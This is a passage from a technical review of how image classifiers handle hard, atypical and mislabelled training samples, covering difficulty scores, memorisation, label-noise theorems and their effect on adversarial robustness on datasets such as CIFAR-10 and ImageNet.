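This "margin" is a difference between network outputs, not a distance from the decision boundary. In the bird example, the gap at that one epoch would be 1 if the image were labelled "bird", −1 if it were labelled "frog" and −3 if it were labelled "ship".

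Data Maps and Data-IQ try to identify ambiguous images as well. Both average p_y, the probability the network assigns to an image's given label, over training and add a second measure. Data Maps uses the variance of p_y between epochs, while Data-IQ uses the average of p_y(1 − p_y). If p_y stays at 0.5 throughout, Data-IQ gives 0.25, its maximum, but Data Maps gives 0 because p_y doesn't change. If p_y alternates between 0 and 1, the results are reversed. The two methods can therefore disagree about which images are ambiguous, but both give a low average and a low second measure for a wrong label whose p_y stays near 0.

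Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, provide evidence that measuring images throughout training helps find wrong labels. They added wrong labels to three modified versions of TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. Discarding the half of the images with the highest loss at the end of training removed 69% to 82% of the wrong labels, while discarding roughly half by their accuracy over the whole of training removed 88% to 99%.

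### Counting attack steps

The scores so far measure disagreement with the label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also describe a score from earlier work on label noise that is closer to a distance from the decision boundary. It is the number of PGD steps needed before the network misclassifies the image:

κ(x, y) = min{ t : f(x + δ_t) ≠ y }

If the attack starts at the original image and moves each pixel value by 2/255 per step, a misclassification at step 3 shows that the margin is at most 6/255. An attack that needs many steps does not show that the margin is large, because it may have missed a misclassified image closer to the original. Recording the step of the first wrong prediction adds almost no computation to adversarial training, because PGD already runs the network at every step.

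The step count is coarse, however. Every image the network misclassifies before the attack gets 0, whether it is mislabelled or just unusual, and every image that survives the attack gets the same maximum value. Dong and colleagues also report that rankings by resistance to perturbation vary more across training methods and architectures than rankings by learning stability, which makes sense because each network has its own decision boundary.

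### Relative Mahalanobis distance

As an alternative to CCSP, Azizmalayeri and colleagues use the network's features, the numbers it computes just before the final class scores. They fit a Gaussian distribution to each class, with its own mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Their paper prints the distance between an image's features h and class k as

MD_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ (h − μ_k)

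The standard Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, which gives less weight to features that normally vary a lot. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25, and an image differs from the class mean by 1 in each. The standard formula adds 0.25 for the first feature and 4 for the second. The printed formula swaps these contributions, so it gives more weight to the less informative difference. This is probably a misprint, because the paper names the standard method.

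The relative distance subtracts MD_0, the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set. The score is the absolute value of the result for the recorded class:

ARMD(x, y) = | MD_y(h) − MD_0(h) |

Azizmalayeri and colleagues remove the images with the lowest values. A value near zero means that an image is no closer to its own class than to the data as a whole, with each distance measured relative to the spread of that class or of the whole data. This rule misses confident label errors, such as a cat that has the label "dog" and features typical of cats. The image is much farther from the dogs than from the data as a whole, so its value is large and positive and it stays in the training set.

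Removing the images with the lowest scores can discard ordinary images and keep borderline and mislabelled ones. Suppose there is one feature, and two classes of equal size have means of −3 and 3 and a variance of 1 each. The whole dataset then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10. With the standard formula, an image at the centre of its own class scores |0 − 0.9| = 0.9, an image halfway between the classes scores 9, and a mislabelled image at the centre of the wrong class scores 35.1. For the class centred on 3, the score is zero at about 2.28 and 4.39, where the images are ordinary members of the class.

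Part of this result holds for any number of features. With the standard formula, the averages of MD_y and MD_0 over the images used to fit the Gaussians both equal the number of features, so their difference averages zero. A value near zero is therefore not in itself a warning sign.

With the covariance as printed, the score in the same example would be zero at about 0.72 and −1.39, between the two classes, so it would select borderline images. The label error would still score 54, well above them. Real features have many more dimensions, so the example cannot show which CIFAR-10 images the researchers removed. But it casts doubt on their conclusion, based on improvements with both scores, that the method is not sensitive to how it detects hard samples. If CCSP and the Mahalanobis score select different images, similar gains could mean that the benefit does not come from removing hard samples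 in particular. The paper does not report how much the two selections overlap.

### Telling wrong labels from difficult images

Researchers can test whether a score separates mislabelled images from difficult but correctly labelled ones only if they know which are which. Forouzesh and Thiran built datasets where this was known. They divided the 200 TinyImageNet classes among five levels of hardness and five levels of label noise, with eight classes for each combination. An image's chance of being given a random label ranged from zero to 40%, depending on its class, which left about 80% of all labels correct.

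Three datasets each used a different method to make classes hard. In the first, the number of images halved with each level of hardness. In the second, easy classes consisted mostly of altered copies of a few photographs, while hard classes kept their full variety. In the third, images were moved towards the decision boundary of a strong pretrained network, and only those whose predicted class did not change were kept.

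A useful method should remove wrong labels but keep correctly labelled images at the highest hardness level. For three methods, the table gives the share of wrong labels removed, then the share of these hard images kept.

| Method | Few images per class | Varied images | Images near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over training, cut at the median | 88% / 0.3% | 90% / 41% | 99% / 59% |
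| Total loss over training | 52% / 12% | 63% / 69% | 97% / 70% |
| Accuracy over training and distance from class centre | 46% / 61% | 43% / 68% | 68% / 77% |

The first method cuts at the median and so discards about half of every dataset, which partly explains why it discarded so many hard images. The second method sets its cut-off by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the scores. In the dataset with few images per class, it discarded only about a sixth of the images, but these included 88% of the hard ones. Images from an underrepresented class have a training loss much like that of mislabelled images.

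The third method, the researchers' own, adds the distance between an image's features and the average features of its labelled class, measured when training accuracy first reaches 50%. They observed that images in hard classes gradually move closer together in feature space, while wrongly labelled images often don't, because they look different from the rest of their assigned class. This method gave the most even results, but it removed fewer than half of the wrong labels in two of the three datasets. On the varied images, total loss did better on both measures.

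The design also favours distance from the class centre, because all images in a class had the same level of hardness, so the centre of a hard class is the average of hard images. A hairless cat among 5,000 ordinary cats would probably be far from the centre, just like a dog labelled "cat". The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can recognise a rare image in an otherwise easy class.

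The researchers also tried the method on a version of CIFAR-10N with about 9% wrong labels. It flagged 10% of the images, compared with 30% for total loss. It is encouraging that 10% is close to the true error rate, but this does not show that the flagged images were the mislabelled ones.

Seedat and colleagues compared 13 scores on eight types of hardness, in more than 14,000 combinations of score, dataset, network and other settings. Their benchmark, H-CAT, changes some of the images or labels in MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, for example by relabelling automobiles as trucks, adding noise, enlarging images or replacing photographs with digits. It then measures how well each score finds the changed samples.

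Random wrong labels and unrelated images were the easiest to find. Atypical crops were harder to find, as were wrong labels that depended on the image, such as "truck" for an automobile. Scores that tracked the network's confidence during training, including AUM, Data Maps and Data-IQ, performed best overall. Differences between scores of the same kind were not statistically significant, so choosing Data Maps over Data-IQ, for example, probably matters little for detection.

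However, these tests compared each type of hard sample with unchanged images, so a score can do well by rating both wrong labels and atypical images as difficult, without separating the two. Seedat and colleagues note that the scores cannot be used to identify which type of hardness a dataset contains. The conditions also differ from those in CIFAR-10. At least 10% of labels were wrong in the mislabelling tests, compared with roughly 0.5% in the audit of CIFAR-10's test set, and ambiguity was not one of the eight types tested.

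Guo studied naturally occurring label errors by counting how many labels were wrong among images that many classifiers misclassified. On ImageNet's validation set, all 66 classifiers misclassified the same 1,892 images. Human relabelling showed that 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Most of the remaining images contained several labelled objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Selecting the same number of images by the lowest average probability the classifiers gave the recorded label worked almost as well, with 58% wrongly labelled.

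On CIFAR-10, the strictest cut-offs left between 13 and 36 test images, about half of which had wrong labels (7 of 13 in one case). This is a much higher proportion than the one in five confirmed in Northcutt and colleagues' audit, although the two studies define errors differently. But a strict cut-off misses most of the errors. The test set has about 80 wrong labels by Guo's definition, so those 7 were fewer than a tenth of the total.

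A looser cut-off can include many correctly labelled images. Lee and colleagues, who call finding the best threshold for removal intractable, treat 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images as hard in several experiments. The earlier estimate of about 270 wrong training labels rises to about 400 with Guo's definition. Even if all of them were among the 10,000 hardest images, at least 96% of that group would be correctly labelled.

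## What memorising hard samples does in ordinary training

Ordinary training usually leads a large network to give almost every training image its recorded label, whether that label is right, wrong or debatable. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class. A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the original labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images.

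Random labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to fit random labels without changing its design or learning-rate schedule, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The network also fitted images made of random pixels, and started to converge sooner on these than on real photographs with random labels. They suggest this is because noise images lie farther apart than photographs of the same class. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels.

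The networks have more than enough parameters for this. The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072 parameters, and the small Inception has about 1.65 million. With weight decay, which penalises large parameters, Inception still fitted the random labels, but AlexNet, an older network, no longer converged.

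*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the result is puzzling. On the classical account, a model does well on new data because it can represent only simple patterns. Such a model would misclassify many training images with random labels. Inception misclassified none, so an inability to memorise can't explain its 85.75% accuracy on real labels.

### Fitting noise without losing accuracy

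Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly, or almost exactly, and still predicts new data nearly as well as possible. According to *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024), it requires a training method that favours certain solutions, such as those with small coefficients, and data that suit this preference.

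A simple construction by Sanyal and colleagues shows that the two halves of the definition don't conflict. Their classifier gives the right answer everywhere except at the mislabelled training images, where it gives the recorded label. It therefore fits the whole training set, including the wrong labels. A test image will almost never match one of those mislabelled images pixel for pixel, so test accuracy is perfect. Real networks don't confine a wrong label to a single point like this, but the closer they come to doing so, the less memorising it reduces test accuracy.

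### The case for memorising rare images

Vitaly Feldman has argued that memorisation can be necessary for high accuracy, and *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) summarises and tests his argument. In his model, the data are a mixture of subpopulations, such as hairless cats or airplanes seen from the cockpit. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. The model assumes that a network must train on at least one member of a subpopulation to classify it accurately.

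If the training set contains a single hairless cat, the network can't infer its label from the other images, so it has to memorise it. It may be impossible to distinguish this image from a mislabelled outlier using the training set alone. If a training method skips all such images, the network will misclassify the hairless cats in the test set. Memorising them all means memorising some useless labels too, but this may do little harm if few test images resemble the images with those labels.

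A simple calculation illustrates how much accuracy a network might lose by not memorising rare examples. Suppose 4% of all images belong to 2,000 rare types, each making up one image in 50,000. In a training set of 50,000 images, about 37% of these types would appear exactly once. About 1.5% of test images would then belong to a type with a single training example, and a network that had not memorised that example would probably misclassify many of them. Feldman proved that this loss of accuracy is significant for typical long-tailed distributions when there are fewer training samples than subpopulations.

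To test the argument on real images, Feldman and Zhang needed to measure memorisation. They define the score of training image i as the difference it makes to the network's accuracy on itself:

mem(i) = P[ h(x_i) = y_i ], trained on S − P[ h(x_i) = y_i ], trained on S without image i

Here S is the training set, h is the trained network, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image would need its own set of networks. The researchers instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the images, and 2,000 on ImageNet. For each CIFAR-100 image, about 2,800 networks trained on it and about 1,200 did not. If 98% of the networks that trained on an image predict its label, and 20% of the others do, its score is 0.78.

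The second term is essentially the consistency score from the previous section. Since networks nearly always fit the images they train on, the memorisation score is usually about one minus the consistency score. When the researchers looked at images with high memorisation scores, they found a mixture of atypical images, outliers and mislabelled images.

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The memorised images therefore helped accuracy more than average, even though some were mislabelled. The gap probably understates the difference between memorised and easily learned images, because about a third of the random set would also have been memorised. Still, 3.4 points is a small loss from removing nearly a third of the data,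 so the average memorised image contributes very little.

Better evidence for the long-tail argument comes from individual pairs of images. Feldman and Zhang define the influence of a training image on a test image as the change in accuracy on the test image when the training image is included in training. They looked for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had a large influence. The images in most pairs were visibly similar, as the argument predicts.

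CIFAR-100 also had many such pairs, and different architectures tended to memorise the same images. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, which the researchers attribute to the dataset's low variety and many examples per class. CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class as CIFAR-100, so its networks probably gain less from memorising. They still gain something, since Sanyal and colleagues found rare CIFAR-10 training images with close matches in the test set.

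A further experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests that memorisation happens in the layers before the last one. The researchers trained one network on all the images, kept its features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. This shortcut failed completely to detect memorised images, probably because the features already reflected every image, including those left out of the retraining.

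### Where fitting hard samples lowers accuracy

The long-tail argument justifies memorising correct labels on rare images, but not a wrong label on an ordinary image of a dog, which resembles thousands of others. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily with that proportion, reaching 90% when all labels were random.

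Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, cite this work as showing that networks can memorise large amounts of label noise without increased test error. The results do not support such a strong claim, because test error did rise, but memorising wrong labels does not account for all of the rise. Randomising half of the labels also leaves the network with only about 55% of its correct labels, which alone would lower its accuracy. Separating the two effects would require comparing this network with one trained only on the correctly labelled images.

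How much harm memorisation does also depends on the dataset. *Benign Overfitting in Classification* reports that a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, overfits benignly (without hurting test performance) on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. To explain the difference, the paper analyses models whose parameters do not greatly outnumber their training examples. Memorisation can therefore help on many individual ImageNet images even though overfitting does harm overall.

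Because networks fit hard samples late, early stopping gives a rough test of whether fitting them harms accuracy on CIFAR-10 with its original labels. If fitting the hardest images did serious damage, test accuracy should peak before the network fits them. Zhang and colleagues found that early stopping did not necessarily help on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with the low error rate in the original labels. But this is weak evidence about any particular image, since a network that stops early also misses useful rare examples.

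Some evidence also suggests that a network can memorise less without losing accuracy. Arpit and colleagues used regularisation to make networks worse at fitting random labels and saw little change in test accuracy on the true labels. Feldman and Zhang argue that this doesn't show memorisation is unnecessary. Even the regularised networks memorised many random labels and fitted the true training data almost perfectly, so they could still have memorised the rare images that mattered.

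### A wrong label near most test images

Memorising wrong labels can also make a classifier vulnerable to attack, even when its accuracy on unaltered images is high. A classifier that is wrong only at mislabelled training points has perfect test accuracy, but an attacker can make it fail on any test image within epsilon of one of those points. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, most test images are that close to one.

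Their Theorem 1 concerns two classes and labels that each flip independently with probability η. It assumes that K balls of radius ρ together contain at least a share c₁ of the data distribution. Each ball must hold at least c₂/K of the distribution, and all the data in a ball must truly belong to one class. Suppose the number of training samples m satisfies

m ≥ (K / (η c₂)) · log(K / δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial error of at least c₁ for perturbations of size 2ρ. Adversarial error is the share of test points that an attack can make the classifier get wrong, which equals one minus robust accuracy.

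The proof has three steps:

1. A random training sample lands in a given ball and has a flipped label with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that none of the m samples does so is at most exp(−ηc₂m/K), which the condition on m makes no larger than δ/K.
2. Adding up this chance over all K balls gives at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every ball therefore contains a mislabelled training sample.
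3. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ are at most 2ρ apart. A test point in the ball can therefore move to the mislabelled sample, where the classifier gives the wrong answer because it has fitted the wrong label.

Suppose 100 equally likely balls together contain 90% of the data, and 1% of labels are wrong. The theorem then needs about 84,500 training samples, about 845 of them mislabelled, to guarantee with 95% probability that any classifier that fits all the samples is vulnerable on at least 90% of test points. A small share of wrong labels is enough because each one makes the classifier vulnerable throughout the ball that contains it.

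The theorem covers every kind of classifier, since the proof uses only the classifier's answers at the training points. Its weakness is the assumption that the data contain dense, single-class balls. Paleka and Sanyal, the second of whom also led the earlier work, see no clear reason why MNIST or CIFAR-10 should contain them. They found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are not much farther apart than images from the same class. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that classes are well separated in pixel space, because the classes are also separate if every image is far from every other. In that case, small balls contain too few images for the theorem to apply.

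### Adding wrong labels to MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem where they could control how easy the labels were to memorise. They took one MNIST image of a "0" and one of a "1", made 4,000 training samples by adding random noise to the pixels, and flipped a share of the labels. They then trained a four-layer network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an epsilon of 64/255.

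When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the samples of each digit were so alike that the network could not fit the flipped labels, and test error and adversarial error both stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, the network used the pixel noise to tell samples apart and fitted every label. Test error rose, and adversarial error rose even more. At a variance of 0.3, the network began to memorise only once there were enough flipped labels. From that point, adversarial error rose rapidly while test error remained very low.

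These results suggest that fitting the wrong labels causes the damage, because the labels did no harm when the network could not memorise them. The timing also supports this. By iteration 20, the network separated the correctly labelled samples well but had not fitted the flipped ones, and the attack found few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, the network had fitted all the flipped samples, and the attack found many more. In a two-dimensional projection of the network's features, most adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled samples with the label the attack had produced. However, points close in feature space may be far apart in pixels, so the projection doesn't show that the attack reached a mislabelled image.

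The researchers then gave random labels to part of the full MNIST training set and, in a separate experiment, part of the CIFAR-10 training set. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet18, DenseNet121 and VGG19. In each case, adversarial error rose sharply as they added noise, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. Memorised noise therefore harms robustness more than accuracy on real photographs too.

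The perturbations in the CIFAR-10 experiment were much smaller than the usual epsilon of 8/255. Paleka and Sanyal estimate from the DenseNet121 results that adversarial error reached 80% at an epsilon of 0.001 with 70% label noise, and at 0.004 with 10% label noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.004 is about one brightness level. At eight levels, the ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard already fails on every test image, so label noise could hardly make it worse. Correcting the labels therefore won't make an ordinary network robust at 8/255. Sanyal and colleagues say that removing noisy labels is not enough, and name poorly learned features as a second cause.

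An example with data on a number line illustrates the role of features. The points lie close to certain whole numbers, and a point's true class depends on the binary digits of the nearest one. A classifier that uses those digits must give the same answer to all points near a number, so it cannot fit a flipped label among them, and it has no test or adversarial error. A classifier built from arbitrary intervals can fit each mislabelled point with its own interval. It also has no test error, but with enough data its adversarial error is at least 10% for any size of perturbation.

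### A stronger theorem and its reach

Paleka and Sanyal remove the assumption about dense, single-class balls. They choose any bounded region C of the input space and let μ(C) be the share of the data in it. The covering number N is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover the region. Their theorem requires

m ≥ (8N / (μ(C) η)) · log(2N / δ)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training set has an adversarial error of at least μ(C)/4 for perturbations of size ρ.

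The proof starts with the more common true class in the region, which accounts for at least half of μ(C). Some of the covering balls may contain almost no data, so the proof discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of this class. It discards at most N balls, which together hold at most half of the class. Each remaining ball is dense enough to contain a mislabelled sample, as in the earlier proof. The remaining balls together hold at least half of the class, and therefore at least a quarter of μ(C), which gives the factor of a quarter.

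The theorem applies to any data in a bounded region, but the covering number of image space is enormous. In L∞ distance, a ball of radius ρ/2 is a cube of side ρ, so covering all possible images takes about (1/ρ)^d cubes, where d is the number of pixel values. For MNIST, with d = 784 and ρ = 0.2, the paper gives the required number of samples as more than 10⁷⁸⁴. Counting cubes of side 0.2 gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is also far too many to collect. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the count at ρ = 8/255 is about 32³⁰⁷², or 10⁴⁶²⁴.

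Real photographs occupy only a small part of this space, so the relevant region might have far fewer dimensions. Paleka and Sanyal use the DenseNet121 results to check whether the explanation could hold with fewer dimensions. In k dimensions, making epsilon four times larger divides the covering number by 4^k, so the noise needed for the same adversarial error should also fall by a factor of about 4^k. In the experiment it fell from 70% to 10%, a factor of seven, which implies a k of about 1.4. That is unrealistically low for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues, for example, found roughly 10 to 20 dimensions for the natural images of a class, and with ten dimensions the noise needed should have fallen by a factor of about a million.

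No proof could close this gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit all the noisy labels while its adversarial error stays close to zero, even with 1.01^d training samples. The points are so far apart that hardly any test point lies near a training sample, so the classifier can confine its errors to the mislabelled points. When the dimension d is 3,072, 1.01^d is about 2 × 10¹³.

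The theorem can still apply to small parts of a dataset. If some images form a tight cluster, one ball may cover them all, and a few wrong labels are enough to put much of the cluster at risk. But this would affect only clustered images, whereas the experiments found high adversarial error across the whole test set. The number of wrong labels near a typical test image therefore does not explain that error.

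### Vulnerability without a wrong label nearby

Another possible explanation is that fitting a wrong label changes the network's answers far from the mislabelled image. Hao and Zhang prove that something similar happens in linear regression, where the model predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. If θ̂ is the vector of fitted weights, moving an input by a distance α can change the prediction by α‖θ̂‖, so large weights make the model fragile. The paper shows that

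adversarial risk ≥ α² · E‖θ̂‖² + standard risk

where standard risk is the model's expected squared error on unaltered inputs, beyond the unavoidable noise.

Suppose there are 100 training examples whose recorded values are each off by about 1, and the model has 10,000 weak features with typical values of 0.01. The model can fit each example's error using that example's combination of weak features. If these combinations are nearly independent, the vector of extra weights has a length of about 10. On a new input, the effects of the weak features mostly cancel out, shifting the prediction by only about 0.1. But an attacker can line up many small changes to the input with the weights, so that moving the input a distance of 0.1 shifts the prediction by about 1.

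Hao and Zhang show that, as the training set grows, standard risk can fall to zero while adversarial risk grows without limit, provided the noise is not too small. Without noise, fitting the data exactly leaves the model robust, so the vulnerability comes from fitting the noise. Ridge regression penalises large weights, but under additional conditions no penalty strength makes both risks small.

Unlike the theorems about balls, this result holds even without a mislabelled example near the test point. But it concerns regression and total (L2) distance, so it is only an analogy for image classifiers under an L∞ attack. The paper extends it to two-layer networks, but only in a regime where they train much like a linear model.

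Paleka and Sanyal suggest a similar mechanism for classifiers. If the data lie along a horizontal line, a classifier can fit a mislabelled point with a T-shaped region whose narrow stem touches the line only at that point and whose wide bar lies just above the line. Test accuracy hardly changes, but a small upward shift would move any point under the bar into the wrong class. When they trained a small network on 50 points in three dimensions with 10% of the labels flipped, it behaved roughly this way. Nearly any point could change class if it moved slightly in the direction in which the data hardly varied.

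This toy example shows that training can produce such regions, but not that they cause the effect on CIFAR-10. The researchers conjecture that, for networks with one hidden layer, label noise guarantees vulnerability at far more realistic sample sizes than their theorem requires.

### Human errors and uniform noise

All of these experiments use uniform noise, in which every image is equally likely to get a wrong label. Paleka and Sanyal prove a limit on how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing which labels to corrupt. With twice the perturbation size and a training set larger by a logarithmic factor, uniform noise causes at least half as much adversarial error as the worst possible choice of labels.

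Label noise can also be much less harmful when it is concentrated in rare groups than when it is uniform. Suppose half of the data fall into 10 common groups and the other half into 10,000 rare ones. If 100 wrong labels are spread evenly over the data, about 50 fall in the common groups, so almost every common group contains one. Around half the test points then share a group with a wrong label. If all 100 fall in rare groups, at most 0.5% of test points do. Paleka and Sanyal prove a general version of this and argue that human labelling errors are concentrated in rare groups, because people are more likely to mislabel unusual images.

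They tested this with the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, of which about 9% are wrong. They trained a 34-layer ResNet until it fitted all of these labels, and compared it with networks trained on the original labels and on labels with 9% uniform noise. Under a PGD attack, the network trained on labels with human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, and the one trained on labels with uniform noise was less robust. Human errors also did less harm than uniform noise on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the majority-vote labels are wrong.

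The images that people mislabelled had higher average memorisation scores than other images of their class, which fits the idea that they are atypical. The scores support this idea only if they were computed with the original labels, because a network has to memorise a wrong label even on a typical image. Human errors also differ from uniform noise because people tend to confuse similar classes, and a network may need to change less to call a cat a dog than to call it a ship. The experiment changes both which images are mislabelled and which wrong labels they get, so it cannot show which matters more.

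The result suggests that memorised label errors add little to the vulnerability of an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10's original labels. Those labels have far fewer errors than the 9% in this experiment, and people made those errors too. Results from random label flips therefore probably overstate the harm from the dataset's own errors.

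## What an epsilon-ball around a hard sample does to the decision boundary

Azizmalayeri and colleagues expect adversarial training to produce "mixed-up decision boundaries" because it makes a network fit a whole epsilon-ball around each hard sample. The simplest cause would be overlap between balls with different labels, because no classifier can give two labels to the same input.

### How far apart the balls are

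Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether epsilon-balls around images with different labels overlap. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. The smallest distance was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 54 brightness levels. Each ball has a radius of 0.031, or 8 levels, so balls with different labels are at least 38 levels apart.

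A few odd images can determine a minimum, so it matters whether the researchers left any out. Their minimum of 0.094 for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, excludes three of 73,257 images, one of them a duplicate with conflicting labels. They describe similar duplicates in a subset of ImageNet, but mention no removals for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports a minimum of 0.211 for the CIFAR-10 training set. Since 54/255 is 0.2118, this probably differs from the researchers' figure only in rounding.

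The measurement uses recorded labels, so it covers mislabelled images too. A cat labelled "dog" is at least 54 levels from every training image labelled "cat". Yang and colleagues also suggest that such datasets contain few images of dogs that look like cats, but pixel distances can't show this, because images that look alike can be far apart in pixels.

Test images are also far from any ball with a different label. The smallest distance between a test image and a differently labelled training image was 0.220, or 56 levels. An attack can move the test image by 8 levels, which leaves it at least 40 levels from the edge of the other image's ball. An attacked image of a horse therefore never enters the ball of a training image labelled "deer". If fitting that ball makes the network misclassify the horse, the cause must be how the network labels the space between the balls.

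These distances are between the images as stored. Training programs usually shift each image by a few pixels and mirror half of them at random, which creates many versions of each. Some of these versions may be closer together than 54 levels, but their balls would overlap only if they were within 16 levels of each other.

### The slope that separation requires

Because the balls do not overlap, a classifier that fits all of them exists. Yang and colleagues construct one for two classes. If X⁺ and X⁻ are the sets of images in each class, and any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, they define

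f(x) = ( dist(x, X⁻) − dist(x, X⁺) ) / 2r

and predict the class from the sign of f. An image in X⁺ is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its output is at least 1. Moving the image by a distance t changes each of the two distances by at most t, and therefore changes f by at most t/r. The sign stays correct for any move smaller than r.

With the CIFAR-10 distances, r is 27 levels, or 0.106, and the slope of f is at most 1/0.106, or about 9.4. Any function that goes from +1 to −1 between two images 0.212 apart must be at least this steep somewhere, since 2/0.212 is about 9.4. At the edge of an 8-level ball, f still has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 − 8/27, or 0.70, so it fits every ball while being no steeper than a function must be to fit the images alone.

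The balls require a steeper function only if the output must stay at its full value across each of them. The change from +1 to −1 must then happen in the space between the balls, which is 0.212 − 0.063 = 0.149 wide, so the minimum slope rises by only about 42%, to 2/0.149, or about 13.4. Cross-entropy is lower when confidence is high throughout the ball, so this steeper slope may be closer to what training optimizes for.

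Ordinary networks are much steeper than this near the images. If the boundary lies within 8 levels of an image, as it does for the ordinarily trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard, an output that falls from 1 at the image to 0 at the boundary has an average slope of at least about 32. Adversarial training therefore requires a gentler slope around each image than ordinary training usually produces. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the most robust methods, including standard adversarial training, also produced the smoothest functions.

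### Fitting every ball and still being wrong

A classifier with a gentle slope can still have a complicated boundary and be inaccurate on new images. Yang and colleagues' construction uses the distance to every image that a class could contain, and nobody has all those images. With only the 50,000 training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training image.

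This classifier fits every training ball on CIFAR-10, but it is almost useless. Park and colleagues tested it with the same distance measure and reported 81.77% on the test set. They label this figure accuracy in their table but treat it as an error rate in their discussion, which would mean about 18% of images were classified correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The distance measure, which is the largest difference in any pixel value, is a poor guide to what an image shows. Within each class, they found pairs of images at the maximum distance of 1.0, because one image is black somewhere the other is white.

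They propose that a dataset needs clustering as well as separation, and prove that the nearest-neighbour classifier is always right if images of the same class are closer together than images of different classes. CIFAR-10 is far from meeting this condition. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is intrinsic to the input space, but this conclusion is too strong. Ordinary networks classify about 95% of the same test images correctly, so classifiers that use other information are not limited by how poorly pixel distance separates the classes.

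The nearest-neighbour classifier also shows that giving wrong labels their own regions can do little damage. Each mislabelled training image passes its label to every input that is closer to it than to any other training image. If every training image were nearest to the same number of test images, the estimated 270 wrong labels would affect about 0.5% of the test set. The boundary would be extremely intricate, but wrong labels would account for very few of the classifier's errors.

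Yang and colleagues attribute the weaknesses of robust networks to their training methods. The robust methods they tested produced networks with large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gaps for two of these methods. This suggests that the networks fit the epsilon-balls around training images in ways that generalise poorly to new images, but it doesn't show that hard samples are responsible.

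### How strongly hard samples pull on the boundary

Hard samples could have a disproportionate effect if they dominate the updates to the network. Lee and colleagues prove a theorem about this for a linear classifier, f(x) = σ(wᵀx + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) and the weight vector w has length 1. For an image labelled +1, the value m = wᵀx + b is its margin, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights has length

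(1 − σ(m)) · ‖x‖

An attack of size ε lowers the margin to m − ε, so the first factor increases. The theorem compares a hard image at a small distance d₁ from the boundary with an easy one at a larger distance d₂. If the hard image is on the correct side and ε is less than (d₁ + d₂)/2, the attack increases the difference between their gradients. The proof also assumes that all images have nearly the same length ‖x‖, so that only the first factor matters.

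The table gives this factor for three images before and after an attack of size 1.

| Image | Margin | Factor before attack | Factor after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hard, on the correct side | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Mislabelled | −4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The difference between the hard and easy images' factors rises from 0.36 to 0.58, as the theorem predicts. But their ratio falls from about 21 to about 13, because the easy image's factor grows by a larger proportion. The hard image therefore gains influence when measured by the difference, but not by the ratio. In a training set with equal numbers of the two images, the hard ones would account for a slightly smaller share of the total gradient under attack than without it.

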